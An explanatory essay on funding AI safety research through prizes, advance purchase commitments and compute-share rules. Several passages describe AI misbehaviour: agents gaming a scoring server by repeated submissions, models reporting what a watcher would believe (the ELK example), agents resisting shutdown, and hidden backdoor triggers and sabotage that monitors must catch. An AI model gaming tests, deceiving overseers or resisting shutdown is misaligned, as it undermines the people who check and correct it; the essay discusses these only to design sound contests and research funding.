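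Coefficient could also lower its hiring standards. Mendel was the only candidate left when he got his job, and he concedes that the team may be too selective. But a poor grantmaker might misdirect tens of millions of dollars, and researchers might spend years on the projects that money funds.

Prizes and other payments for results would require fewer people to choose grantees in advance. Large grants also save grantmakers' time, which helps explain the appeal of Resolution. In six weeks, Coefficient committed roughly as much money to Resolution as its three technical investigators had given out in all of 2025. Resolution will pass a small part of the money on to other researchers, and Irving and his research directors will decide how to spend most of the rest.

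## Prizes, from self-driving cars to alignment

Pull funding pays for results after someone delivers them, through prizes or promised purchases, so the funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed. In 2004, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered a $1 million prize for the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of desert in less than ten hours with nobody on board or steering remotely.

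Fifteen vehicles started DARPA's race on 13 March 2004, and the best of them travelled 7.5 miles. DARPA awarded no prize, but it announced another race the next day and later doubled the prize to $2 million. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. All but one of the 23 finalists went further than the best vehicle of 2004.

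The test was clear and hard to cheat on. DARPA closed the area around the route more than two months before the race and revealed the exact course only two hours before each start, so teams couldn't prepare a vehicle for particular bends. In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) also describes reducing 195 applicants to 23 finalists. Staff watched 136 videos, visited 118 teams, and invited 43 to a trial on a racetrack. Teams that scored well at each stage tended to do well later, which suggests the cheap early checks measured the right thing.

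Running the contest cost about $7.8 million on top of the prize, or $40,000 per applicant. Much of this went to safety and logistics, such as radio towers and 30 pickup trucks to follow the vehicles. The teams paid for their own work, and more than 1,000 people on the semi-finalist teams gave up much of their spare time.

The contest also changed careers. By 2006, applicants to engineering programs at the participating universities were mentioning the race. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, and Chris Urmson, from a rival team at Carnegie Mellon, both went on to lead Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. A third contest in 2007 added traffic and road rules, and six of the 11 vehicles finished. In a retrospective, DARPA (2014) credited the races with creating a research community but conceded that their effect on the technology wasn't easy to quantify. Some of the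 people involved might have built driverless cars anyway.

### The Moon prize that nobody won

A prize with a clear test can still fail if entrants can't raise enough money to compete. The Google Lunar XPRIZE, announced in 2007, offered $30 million in prizes, including $20 million for the first privately funded team to land a spacecraft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition images. In January 2018, XPRIZE, the foundation that ran the contest, announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch by the March deadline. It blamed the difficulty of raising money, along with technical and regulatory problems. According to SpaceNews, the organisers had already decided against extending the deadline again.

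Stanford's team could start with an ordinary Volkswagen. DARPA noted that all the vehicles in the 2005 race were mechanically able to finish, so the contest was mostly about software. A lunar team needed a spacecraft and a rocket before it could test its ideas. The lunar teams and their parent companies raised more than $300 million, ten times the total prize money, and this still wasn't enough.

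XPRIZE paid more than $6 million for milestones and cites new space companies in four countries as a benefit. But the main prize shifted nearly all the risk to the teams. That appeals to funders, who pay little if everyone fails, but it also means they can't expect a prize alone to finance very expensive research.

### What funders and researchers know

In *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, Wright (1983) made the first formal comparison of patents, prizes and research contracts that allowed for researchers knowing things the funder doesn't. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) explain the reasoning in *Intellectual Property*. If everybody knew what each invention would cost and be worth, a government could choose the best projects and pay on delivery. Patents are useful when only companies know enough to choose projects, but they let the inventor charge a monopoly price.

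| Method | What the funder has to know | Who chooses the projects | Who loses if research fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Little in advance | Researchers | Researchers |
| Prize | Which result it wants, and its value | Researchers | Researchers |
| Contract | Which projects and people are promising | The funder | The funder |

In practice, contracts and prizes overlap. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that a scientist who takes a grant and delivers nothing will struggle to get another.

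*Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011) concludes that prizes suit a funder who can specify a need but doesn't know which technology will meet it. DARPA was in this position. Since AI companies hardly rely on patents, the choice for alignment is mainly between prizes and contracts.

It also depends on how many researchers will enter. Suppose a solution is worth $10 million to society, an attempt costs $500,000, and each team has an independent 20 percent chance of success. If several teams succeed, each has an equal chance of winning the prize. A seventh team adds about $524,000 of expected value, slightly more than it costs, but an eighth adds only about $419,000, so seven teams is best for society.

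If the funder offers the full $10 million, 19 teams will enter, since each can still expect to win about $519,000. The later entrants mostly take prize money from the earlier ones, as in business stealing. Seven teams produce an expected gain of $4.4 million after research costs, while 19 produce less than $0.4 million. A prize of $4.5 million would attract exactly seven. But the funder would have to know the teams' costs and chances of success to choose that amount, and if it knew those, it might hire seven teams directly instead.

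### Alignment contests so far

Alignment researchers have run several contests, all with far smaller prizes. *From Announcement* reports more than 40 entries in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, at the end of 2017. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano had planned to give $5,000 but shared $15,000 among six winners. The fourth round drew about 30 fewer entries than the first. A participant commenting on the *Announcement* of that round's winners suspected that many people had given up because the winning entries looked too polished to compete with.

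In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, which means training a model to answer simple questions honestly when it knows the answer. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief hacks the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The AI knows the diamond is gone, but training on people's answers might teach it to report whatever someone watching the screen would believe.

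The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample listed so far. One common idea was to reward the model for giving different answers when a diamond was present and when it was missing, even if the camera image was the same. The Center's counterexample was a model that varied its answers at random.

The contest drew 197 proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 and another 24 received $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the Center, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The judges admitted they had made many fuzzy decisions and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

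A later contest, described in *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was how to design a useful AI that shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent or cause that instruction. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $75,000 for the shutdown contest.

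*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* lists seven main winners from 118 submissions, with prizes totaling $61,000. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the largest, $16,000, mainly for two theorems. Roughly, they show that under certain conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more situations in which it tries to influence whether people shut it down. Researchers can look for a safe design by asking which of those conditions an agent could violate. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two desirable properties of such an agent can't both hold.

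Other awards are harder to assess. A judge said that one $11,000 entry showed an unusually good grasp of its problem but that its proposal wasn't particularly promising. Another $6,000 went to a paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues on using language models to write tests for language models. The paper was useful but would probably have been written without the contest.

Altogether, the first round of the 2017 prize, the latent knowledge contest and the AI Alignment Awards paid out about $355,000. That is less than the average grant from the Alignment Project, the British fund discussed earlier. The money bought some clearer problem statements and impossibility results, but no solutions to any of the problems. Prizes of this size give little evidence about what $10 million would do.

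### Which safety problems suit a prize

New wealth from AI companies may now make much larger contests affordable. In August 2026, Oscar Delaney's *AI safety prizes* surveyed the main fields of AI safety to see where contests might work. He favours contests when nobody can predict the winner, when judges can easily check a solution, and when publicity would attract people whom the money alone would not.

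He is most hopeful about ways to verify how companies use their chips. For example, a funder could reward a working device that limits a data centre to running existing models, so that the owner can't secretly train new ones. Engineers could specify its cost and performance in detail.

Delaney thinks prizes suit alignment science badly because nobody can specify precisely what a solution should look like. He considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid only if a diverse panel of researchers agrees with high certainty that someone has solved alignment. But he expects progress to come in many small steps, which a single prize at the end would reward poorly. Annual prizes for the best paper would reward those steps, though judging them would take up experts' time. He suggests limiting some prizes to people outside frontier companies, who are likely to care more about the cash.

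AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, falls somewhere between chips and alignment in how well it suits prizes. Delaney thinks some interpretability problems are also suitable, but he would not offer prizes for AI policy, where judging an idea can be harder than coming up with it.

Delaney adds that if a funder's investments are growing fast, paying a prize later could be more than twice as good as paying a grant now. A reader replied that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the researchers do. Suppose both can double their money in a year. The funder can turn $10 million into a $20 million prize by waiting, but a researcher will value $20 million next year no more than $10 million today, so the larger prize attracts no more effort.

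Delay saves money if researchers have only ordinary savings accounts while the funder owns fast-growing shares. But it can backfire with a small team that borrows at high interest or has to give investors a large stake, because that team may discount the future more heavily than a foundation does.

The value of alignment work often takes years to appear, which is another reason to wait. Another reader proposed a $1 billion fund that would judge each year's contributions once a year for the following ten years. Each time, a jury would have $10 million to award. Research that looked minor at first could still win after people had used it.

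### When AI agents enter

A prize can attract more teams when research is cheaper. If a $10 million prize is certain to have one winner and all teams have equal chances, teams will enter until their total costs reach about $10 million. If each entry costs $500,000, about 20 teams will enter. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment cost about $18,000. If a serious entry costs $20,000, the same prize can attract up to 500 teams.

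Suppose an expert review costs $20,000 per entry. Judging 20 teams would cost $400,000, but judging 500 would cost $10 million, as much as the prize. In general, judging costs as much as the prize whenever reviewing an entry costs as much as producing it. This is most likely for alignment research that is hard to check.

More entries also mean more false winners. If judges wrongly accept 1 percent of failed solutions, 20 failed solutions will produce at least one false winner about one time in five, and 500 will produce five on average. An agent that can produce hundreds of attempts may also submit the one that best exploits the judges' weaknesses.

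The extra entries may not add much variety. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin show in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that running several projects on one problem isn't necessarily wasteful, because any of them might fail, but that similar projects tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose each of 500 entries has a 1 percent chance of success. If the chances are independent, at least one entry will almost certainly succeed. If the entries contain only ten different ideas, the chance is less than 10 percent. Even people's proposals on latent knowledge fell into a few families, and proposals from copies of the same AI model might overlap more.

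A funder could also spend the $10 million running 500 attempts itself and let the agents share what they find. This would avoid much of the duplication and secrecy of a contest. By Wright's reasoning, the prize is better only if outsiders know something useful that the funder doesn't, such as an unusual idea or a better way to direct agents.

### Designing a better contest

DARPA's staged selection is one way to control the cost of judging. Testing 500 entries automatically at $100 each would cost $50,000. Reviewers could then spend $2,000 on each of the best 50 and $20,000 on each of the last ten. The total would be $350,000, compared with $10 million if all 500 entries received the $20,000 review. This works only if the automatic test seldom rejects the best ideas. DARPA could check its early scores against the race results, but alignment researchers often have no equivalent final test.

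Charging every entrant the $20,000 cost of review would also help, because the fees would pay the judges and doubling the cost of entry would halve the number of entries to 250. But it would exclude people without money, who already have trouble financing work for a prize they may not win. Gallini and Scotchmer describe a case in which the best arrangement combines fixed payments with prizes. An alignment contest could give promising applicants computing power early and save the rest of the money for results.

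Competition also discourages sharing. Delaney warns that teams may hide their early findings and tools, causing others to waste effort repeating the work. He suggests smaller prizes for partial results and informative failures, if the winners publish them. One winner of the latent knowledge contest privately rewarded sharing by giving a quarter of a prize to someone whose earlier comment had helped, according to a discussion of *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. DARPA required every team to write a technical paper and published them all.

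Requiring openness can deter strong entrants, though. *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation* (Davis and Davis, 2004) describes how Wilbur and Orville Wright stayed out of flying contests for years after making the first aeroplane flight. They feared that others would copy them and concentrated on patents and military buyers. An AI company with a commercially valuable safety method might likewise refuse to enter if it had to reveal the method.

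The most serious danger is that an entry could meet the criteria without solving the problem. Hidden tests help, as DARPA's secret route did. Anthropic's agents extracted correct answers by submitting repeatedly to a scoring server, so a contest would need to limit each team's attempts and stop teams from entering under many names. Organisers could also write the final test after entries close.

An expert panel can reject an entry that passes the test by a trick. But if the panel's standards are vague, entrants will try to please the judges, and the funder can find excuses not to pay. Gallini and Scotchmer raise this second worry about vaccine prizes. A contest could limit the panel's power by listing the grounds for rejection in advance and having an independent organisation hold the money.

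### Three results that a funder could specify

A prize for an AI supervisor that catches sabotage by other models might work. Delaney suggests testing whether a supervisor built from a weak model can detect harmful actions by a stronger model that researchers have deliberately misaligned. A funder could award the prize to the first team whose supervisor catches 95 percent of hidden sabotage in coding tasks while wrongly flagging no more than 1 percent of honest work, within a fixed computing budget. These thresholds are illustrative. The main weakness is that a model trained to misbehave for a contest may be easier to catch than one that developed harmful aims by itself.

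A prize could also reward a tool for finding hidden behaviour. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 in prizes for discovering the secret trigger in a model they had altered. A larger contest could use 40 new models, half of them with a trigger. To win, a tool might have to find at least 18 of the 20 triggers and raise no more than one false alarm. The organisers would know the answers, so judging would be cheap. Delaney worries that prizes for particular interpretability methods could be out of date within a year, but this contest would let entrants choose their own methods.

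A funder could also offer a prize for a mathematical proof. In debate, for example, it could state precise rules and ask entrants to prove or disprove that an honest debater can always win before a judge with limited abilities. If entrants wrote their proofs in a language that a computer can check, judging 500 entries would cost little more than judging five. Experts would still have to decide whether the assumptions describe real AI systems well enough to be useful, but they could do that once, before the contest opened.

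## Advance purchase commitments: the pneumococcal vaccine and safety tools

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to subsidise its purchase, if it meets a set standard. A prize pays for a discovery once, but a new vaccine does little good until someone builds a factory and makes millions of doses. Under a commitment, the developer earns money on every unit it sells, so it has a reason to finish the product and to make enough of it.

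The best-known commitment began in 2007, when five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated at the time that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year.

### Why the promise has to come first

Suppose a vaccine costs $300 million to develop and $1 a dose to make, and poor countries need 100 million doses. The company breaks even at $4 a dose. But once it has spent the $300 million, selling at $2 is better than not selling, and the buyers know it. If they bargain the price down to $2, the company loses $200 million. A company that expects this won't develop the vaccine, even if the buyers would rather pay $4 than go without it.

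Economists call this a hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, add that politicians come under pressure to push prices down once a vaccine exists. Even a company that already sells a vaccine in rich countries may build too little capacity for poor ones, because buyers can bargain just as hard after the factory is finished.

### How the $1.5 billion worked

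The commitment had four main steps:

1. Donors pledged the money, and the World Bank guaranteed that it would be there.
2. The WHO set criteria for the vaccine, and an independent committee judged whether each product met them.
3. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, invited companies to sign ten-year contracts to supply a certain number of doses a year for at most $3.50 each. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, paid this price with a contribution from the country receiving them.
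4. Each company also earned a share of the $1.5 billion, in proportion to how much of the projected need of 200 million doses a year it promised to supply. It received this as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of its doses.

In Gavi's example, a company offers 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the need, so it can earn a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. Over ten years it supplies 500 million doses, at up to $7 each for the first 107 million and up to $3.50 each for the rest. The higher early price helps pay for the factory, and the $3.50 cap keeps the vaccine affordable afterwards.

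Linking the subsidy to promised supply was important. Kremer and colleagues explain that if the fund had paid a bonus on every dose, a company with no competitors could have kept a small factory and still collected all the money, though more slowly.

The guarantee had gaps, though. The donors' pledges were legally binding, but companies still depended on countries ordering the vaccine and on Gavi raising money for the base price, according to *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), a review of the design by Dalberg, a consulting firm Gavi hired. The base price was the larger expense. Gavi spent $3.3 billion on pneumococcal vaccines between 2009 and 2020, more than twice the original fund.

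### Vaccines that were already on the way

Three vaccines qualified, from GSK, Pfizer and, much later, the Serum Institute of India. Gavi reports that its support had helped 60 countries immunise more than 215 million children by the end of 2019. Kremer and colleagues estimate the number of lives saved at about 700,000 and the initial cost at $83 per year of healthy life.

These figures show that the vaccine was an excellent purchase, but not how much of the benefit came from the commitment. To estimate that, Kremer and colleagues compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi paid for over a similar period without such a commitment. Use of the pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

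This comparison uses one other vaccine and comes from economists who had helped design the commitment. Gavi's final evaluation compared the pneumococcal vaccine with three others and also concluded that the commitment had probably increased coverage. But it noted that countries might have wanted this vaccine anyway, because the disease was so common.

The evidence that the commitment sped up research is much weaker. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objects in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because it was too expensive. Kremer and colleagues agree that the target was close, since vaccines for the strains common in developing countries were already in late-stage trials. Gavi's evaluation found no evidence that the commitment accelerated the development of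 new vaccines. The commitment did encourage companies to put several doses in one vial, which lowered costs.

So the $1.5 billion mainly bought capacity and speed, and some of the capacity may have been built without it. According to Dalberg, GSK seems to have begun planning a large factory in Singapore for low-income markets before discussions about the commitment started. Supply also fell short early on. MSF reports that shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine in 23 countries, and that an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it as a result. The shortages of rotavirus vaccine were worse, however.

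MSF also thinks the donors overpaid. Pfizer and GSK received 82 percent of the fund, and in most of Dalberg's simulations they earned at least the 10 to 20 percent return that would have persuaded them to take part. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less, but they defend the price because a refusal would have led to so many deaths. They calculate that if the savings from a $2 price had gone to health programmes costing $1,638 per year of healthy life, offering $2 would have been better only if the chance of refusal was below 1.5 percent. If the programmes had cost $150 per year of healthy life, the threshold would have been 25 percent.

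Kremer and Rachel Glennerster's original 2004 proposal was for diseases such as malaria, where the scientific problem was still unsolved. The pneumococcal programme didn't test the idea on a problem of that kind. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020), Kremer, Levin and Snyder find that the best design depends heavily on how far the product is from completion. When it is far off, the funder knows less about what will work and has more trouble writing the standard the product must meet.

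### Paying for carbon removal before it works at scale

Frontier, a group of companies that buys carbon removal, is closer to the original idea. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched it in 2022 with $925 million, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. They promised to buy permanent removal of carbon dioxide from the air when hardly anyone was selling it.

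Frontier combines pull funding with some push funding. Young companies can get roughly $250,000 to $1.5 million for carbon they haven't removed yet. More mature companies sign contracts worth about $10 million to $50 million, and Frontier pays only if they deliver. The early money helps start-ups with the financing problem that stopped the teams in the Moon contest.

By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.8 million tons of carbon removal, an average of $370 a ton. Frontier's *Progress* page lists 91,837 tons delivered, 5 percent of the total, and warns that some of the rest may never arrive. In a January letter to its buyers, Frontier (2026) blamed late deliveries on problems with scaling up equipment, long waits for storage and slow verification. But in 2025 its suppliers began building plants and projects that should eventually remove another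 1.4 million tons a year.

Frontier probably deserves some credit for getting these companies started. It reported in its 2024 update that its buyers were the first customers for 26 of the 33 companies with early purchases. The industry has grown from about a dozen companies to hundreds since 2022, though climate policy and other investors also contributed.

Frontier's standard is a ton of carbon dioxide removed, which is the same whether a machine filters it from the air or crushed rock absorbs it. Frontier could therefore buy from more than 20 kinds of technology without choosing one in advance, an advantage that many research goals lack. Measuring the ton was still hard. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) says that in 2022 no independent registry had rules for certifying permanent removal. The companies and their customers needed those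 rules to confirm deliveries.

That announcement also raised the total commitment to $1.8 billion, with Anthropic among the new buyers. Frontier now worries most about what happens when its own money runs out, so it wants each new deal to have a plausible source of later demand, such as a government that requires polluters to pay for carbon removal. Gavi kept buying vaccines after the subsidised doses, but carbon removal has no equivalent buyer yet.

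### Topping up the price of an audit

Governments have started to use these commitments in AI, but for hardware. In December 2026, the UK announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British chip companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The UK government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) describes the state as an early customer for their chips, which will go into computers for public research. The contracts are fairly easy to write because a buyer can count chips and test their speed.

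Safety tools are a harder case than vaccines. Under a 2026 proposal, donors would top up the price whenever a laboratory uses a tool that meets a published specification. The tool might be interpretability software or a system for third-party audits, in which an outside organisation checks a model or the company that makes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests that the US government use advance market commitments for interpretability or act as its first buyer.

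For example, a new auditing tool costs $30 million to develop and has a 40 percent chance of working. If it works, the developer expects to sell 10,000 audits. Each costs $1,000 to run, and laboratories will pay $2,000. The expected margin is

0.4 × 10,000 × ($2,000 − $1,000) = $4 million.

Nobody would spend $30 million to earn $4 million. To break even, the developer needs another $26 million on average. Since it expects to sell 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000 audits on average, the top-up has to be

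$26 million / 4,000 = $6,500 an audit.

The funder must therefore set aside $65 million, but it pays nothing if the tool fails, so its expected cost is $26 million.

A grant of $26 million would also let the developer break even, at the same expected cost to the funder. Like a prize, the top-up is better than a grant when developers know more than the funder about their chances. Another company that knows its tool has only a 10 percent chance of working might still take the grant. But with the top-up it would expect to earn back only $7.5 million of its $30 million, so it would stay away. The top-up also tests whether laboratories want the result.

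The subsidy is worthwhile only if people outside the laboratories benefit enough from the audits. Each audit costs $8,500 on average, including development and the risk of failure. If an audit is worth only $2,000 to the laboratory, it must be worth at least $6,500 to everyone else combined. An audit that might stop a dangerous release could be worth that much, but its value is very hard to measure.

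The required top-up also changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Top-up per audit | Total if the tool works |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $6,500 | $65 million |
| Investors want 20% a year and wait two years for the income | $9,800 | $98 million |
| The chance of success is 20% | $14,000 | $140 million |
| Laboratories buy only 5,000 audits | $14,000 | $70 million |

If the funder promises $6,500 per audit and only 5,000 audits happen, the developer expects to recover $15 million of its $30 million. A rival that takes half the market has the same effect. Kremer and colleagues note that saving some of the money for later entrants weakens the incentive to be first, which does the most harm when the product is far from ready. The pneumococcal programme kept some money back, and the Serum Institute eventually offered a vaccine at $2 a dose. But Gavi's evaluation found that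 this came too late to create much price competition during the programme.

A generous top-up also creates an incentive for fraud. The developer in the example receives $6,500 from the funder for each audit, which costs $1,000 to run. It could secretly refund a laboratory's $2,000 fee, pay the laboratory another $5,000 to order an audit nobody needs, and still make $500. Demand for vaccines is limited because each child needs only a few doses, but a contract for audits would need to set a limit, such as one subsidised audit for each major version of a model.

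### Few buyers and a moving standard

Gavi's programme covered 73 countries, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. With five laboratories each buying 2,000 of the 10,000 audits, losing one would cut the developer's sales by a fifth, and a laboratory can use this to demand a lower price. The top-up alone more than covers the cost of running an audit, so the developer would rather charge a laboratory nothing than lose it as a customer. If every laboratory paid nothing, the developer would expect to recover only $22 million. The top-up therefore leaves part of the hold-up problem in place unless the contract also sets a minimum price.

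One advantage of having so few buyers is that they could all sign the commitment themselves before development begins, as Frontier's founding companies did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, predicts that audits will give others more confidence to invest in AI and use it in high-stakes industries. Banks and hospitals might therefore contribute too. But a laboratory that fears a bad result may refuse to be audited at any price, and an auditor can't examine a model's internals without the laboratory's permission.

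The specification may also go out of date. Gavi's contracts run until 2029, which is reasonable because the pneumococcal bacterium changes slowly compared with AI. An interpretability tool built for this year's models might not work on next year's. Even for current models, the Federation of American Scientists concedes that standard measures of interpretability may be premature.

A funder could specify a result and leave the method open, as Frontier does. It might pay for any tool that passes the hidden-trigger test from the previous section on the newest models. The test would get harder as models change, which the developer can't control. It might spend $30 million and then find that new models had made the test impossible. As with prizes, the funder might change the rules to avoid paying, so an independent committee like the one for vaccines would have to approve any changes. Smaller commitments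 lasting a year or so would limit the damage from a bad specification, but they would suit only tools that are cheap to develop or nearly finished.

Kremer and colleagues recommend that customers pay part of the price when a product is far from completion. They imagine a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic engineering has wiped out the mosquitoes that spread the disease. If countries have to contribute, they won't order the vaccine, and donors won't waste money on it. Requiring laboratories to pay their $2,000 could screen out an obsolete tool in the same way. The test would be imperfect, because laboratories might also decline a useful tool that mostly benefits others.

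Companies that already sell audits or interpretability software would probably lobby for a specification that fits their products. Kremer and colleagues saw this danger with vaccines, because companies close to the market have the most reason to get involved in the politics. The researchers suggest letting several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the funding.

### When laboratories can build or copy the tool

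A poor country can't easily make its own pneumococcal vaccine, but AI companies already do much of the leading work on interpretability. In the example, a laboratory can buy the 2,000 audits it needs for $4 million or run them with its own tool for $2 million, so it will build a tool if it can do so for less than $2 million. This might be possible even for a $30 million tool, because at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues estimated for an AI agent, $2 million would buy 500,000 hours of work, before any computing costs for experiments. Outside developers would have to worry that agents could copy their product soon after it went on sale.

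If laboratories could claim the top-up for their own tools, donors might pay for work the laboratories had already planned, as may have happened with GSK's factory. Independent audits avoid much of this problem because a laboratory can't provide an outside opinion of itself. Each audit also needs trained staff and secure computers, so there is a service to sell even if everyone knows the method. Where good methods already exist and auditors are scarce, a commitment to buy audits would resemble the pneumococcal programme, which was better at expanding supply than at speeding up research.

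A general alignment method is much less like a vaccine. Each child needs new doses from a factory, but a laboratory that has read how a training method works can use it on every later model without buying anything. A subsidy on each sale therefore wouldn't help the researcher who developed the method, because there would be no sales to subsidize.

A funder could instead offer a prize for adoption. For example, it could promise the inventor of a published method $10 million for each of the first five leading laboratories that used the method in a released model. The method would be free to copy, and the inventor would earn more if laboratories found it useful. The prize would favour methods that help with current products over those meant for future systems. The funder would also need to know how each laboratory had trained its models, which most laboratories keep secret.

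## Rules that make AI companies pay: compute floors, disclosure and insurance

Grants, prizes and purchase commitments all need someone outside the AI companies to provide the money. A government could instead require the companies to do more safety research themselves, or make them bear more of the cost of accidents so that they choose to do more of it.

### A quarter of the chips for safety

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent AI researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in July 2026, by its own conservative count. Newer proposals would require companies to use a set share of their compute, rather than their budgets, for safety.

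AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is the best-developed proposal. It came out a week after more than a thousand AI employees asked for help in controlling the pace of AI. It would have the US government require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would keep earning money from customers, but they would have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by other companies' AI. Otherwise, the compute used to serve customers could also help advance capabilities research.

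The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent and rise once the rules worked. That starting level is low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, though extra time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with alignment. Gan's best plans also changed the shares as capabilities advanced.

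Chinese companies would not have to follow an American rule. The group estimates that the US leads in capabilities by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up even if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. If that is right, the United States could keep the rule for a while and drop it if China came close to catching up.

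*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a simpler rule, a cap on the compute that companies use for all research and development. Regulators wouldn't need to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. But in the small model, the cap also reduces safety research. A laboratory with 60 units of compute gives 10 to safety and 50 to capabilities. If a cap halves the total, the laboratory keeps the same ratio, and safety falls to 5 units. Dangerous models would arrive later, but with less safety research done each year until then.

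The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposes that the government wait until automated research passes a defined level of risk, then encourage companies to move resources from the risky research to serving customers or to safety. This avoids imposing costs too early, but somebody has to notice in time that the threshold has been passed.

### Product work with a safety label

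A minimum share gives companies a reason to relabel existing work as safety research. In the small model, a 25 percent minimum requires 15 units of safety research instead of 10. The laboratory can move 5 units from capabilities to safety, or it can call 5 units of product work "safety" without changing the work. It could often defend the label, since work that makes an agent more reliable for customers may also make the agent safer.

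Even a real increase in spending may produce little useful research. A company that didn't want the extra research has no reason to pick the most useful projects, and it may not have enough good ideas or skilled staff to fill a quarter of its data centres. A minimum based on compute also doesn't reward research that needs few chips. A laboratory could meet it by dropping a theoretical project that uses little compute and running a large experiment from which researchers learn little.

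AI Futures Project would deter companies from relabelling capabilities research as safety research by making them publish the results of everything they did with their safety compute, along with nearly all of the code. A company could keep some things secret by prior agreement, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Outside auditors with full access would decide on other exceptions and make sure that any progress in capabilities was published. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would therefore pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

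Requiring publication weakens the temptation to cheat but may not remove it. Suppose a unit of compute earns a company $10 million when used for secret capabilities research, $2 million for published capabilities research, and $1 million for published safety research. Publication cuts the reward for cheating from $9 million to $1 million. But the company has to use the unit for something, so it would still prefer capabilities research. Auditors would still have to check what the research was for, though companies would have much less reason to fight them.

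Requiring companies to publish their alignment research also fits well with requiring them to spend a minimum share of compute on it. As Arrow argued, a company that has to give its discoveries away normally does less research. The minimum prevents the company from cutting its research below that level, so other companies can use the discoveries for free without reducing the supply of research.

But too much openness would make the research less useful. A company won't use its best production code in an experiment if it has to publish that code, and results from older systems might not apply to its newest models. AI Futures Project thinks a private version might work about as well. Auditors would check that the research was about safety, estimate what the company could earn from any capabilities insights, and adjust the minimum accordingly.

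AI Futures Project would let companies donate compute to outside safety nonprofits instead of using it themselves. A government could also collect money for a common research fund. If Anthropic kept spending on research and development at its rate from the first half of 2026, a 5 percent levy on that spending would raise almost $1 billion a year from Anthropic alone, about six times Coefficient Giving's whole grant to Resolution. Companies couldn't meet the levy by relabeling other work as safety research. But the fund would share the problems of other outside funders, including scarce grantmakers, limited access to models, and companies that cut their own safety research in response.

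### Keeping records of the chips

A rule about compute needs a way to find out where the compute went. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose one that works in four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, recording how long it took, who ran it, and which chips, data or models it used.
2. It converts the different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs, using both AI and people. Any job that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.
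3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work. It picks these at random, with larger projects more likely to come up.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's compute when unrestricted and 20 percent during a slowdown, when customers get 51 percent. The 66 percent seems to include 2 percent that serves customers but produces text the company later trains on. Only 4 percent goes to research that doesn't advance capabilities. Most of the compute freed by the slowdown goes to customers, so limiting capabilities research doesn't by itself lead to much more safety research.

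The random sample would catch large-scale relabelling. If a fifth of the compute that a company calls "other work" is really capabilities research, a sample of 30 will almost certainly include some of it. If the proportion is 5 percent, the chance is still 79 percent. However, a reader has to recognise a capabilities project from a few lines written by the company.

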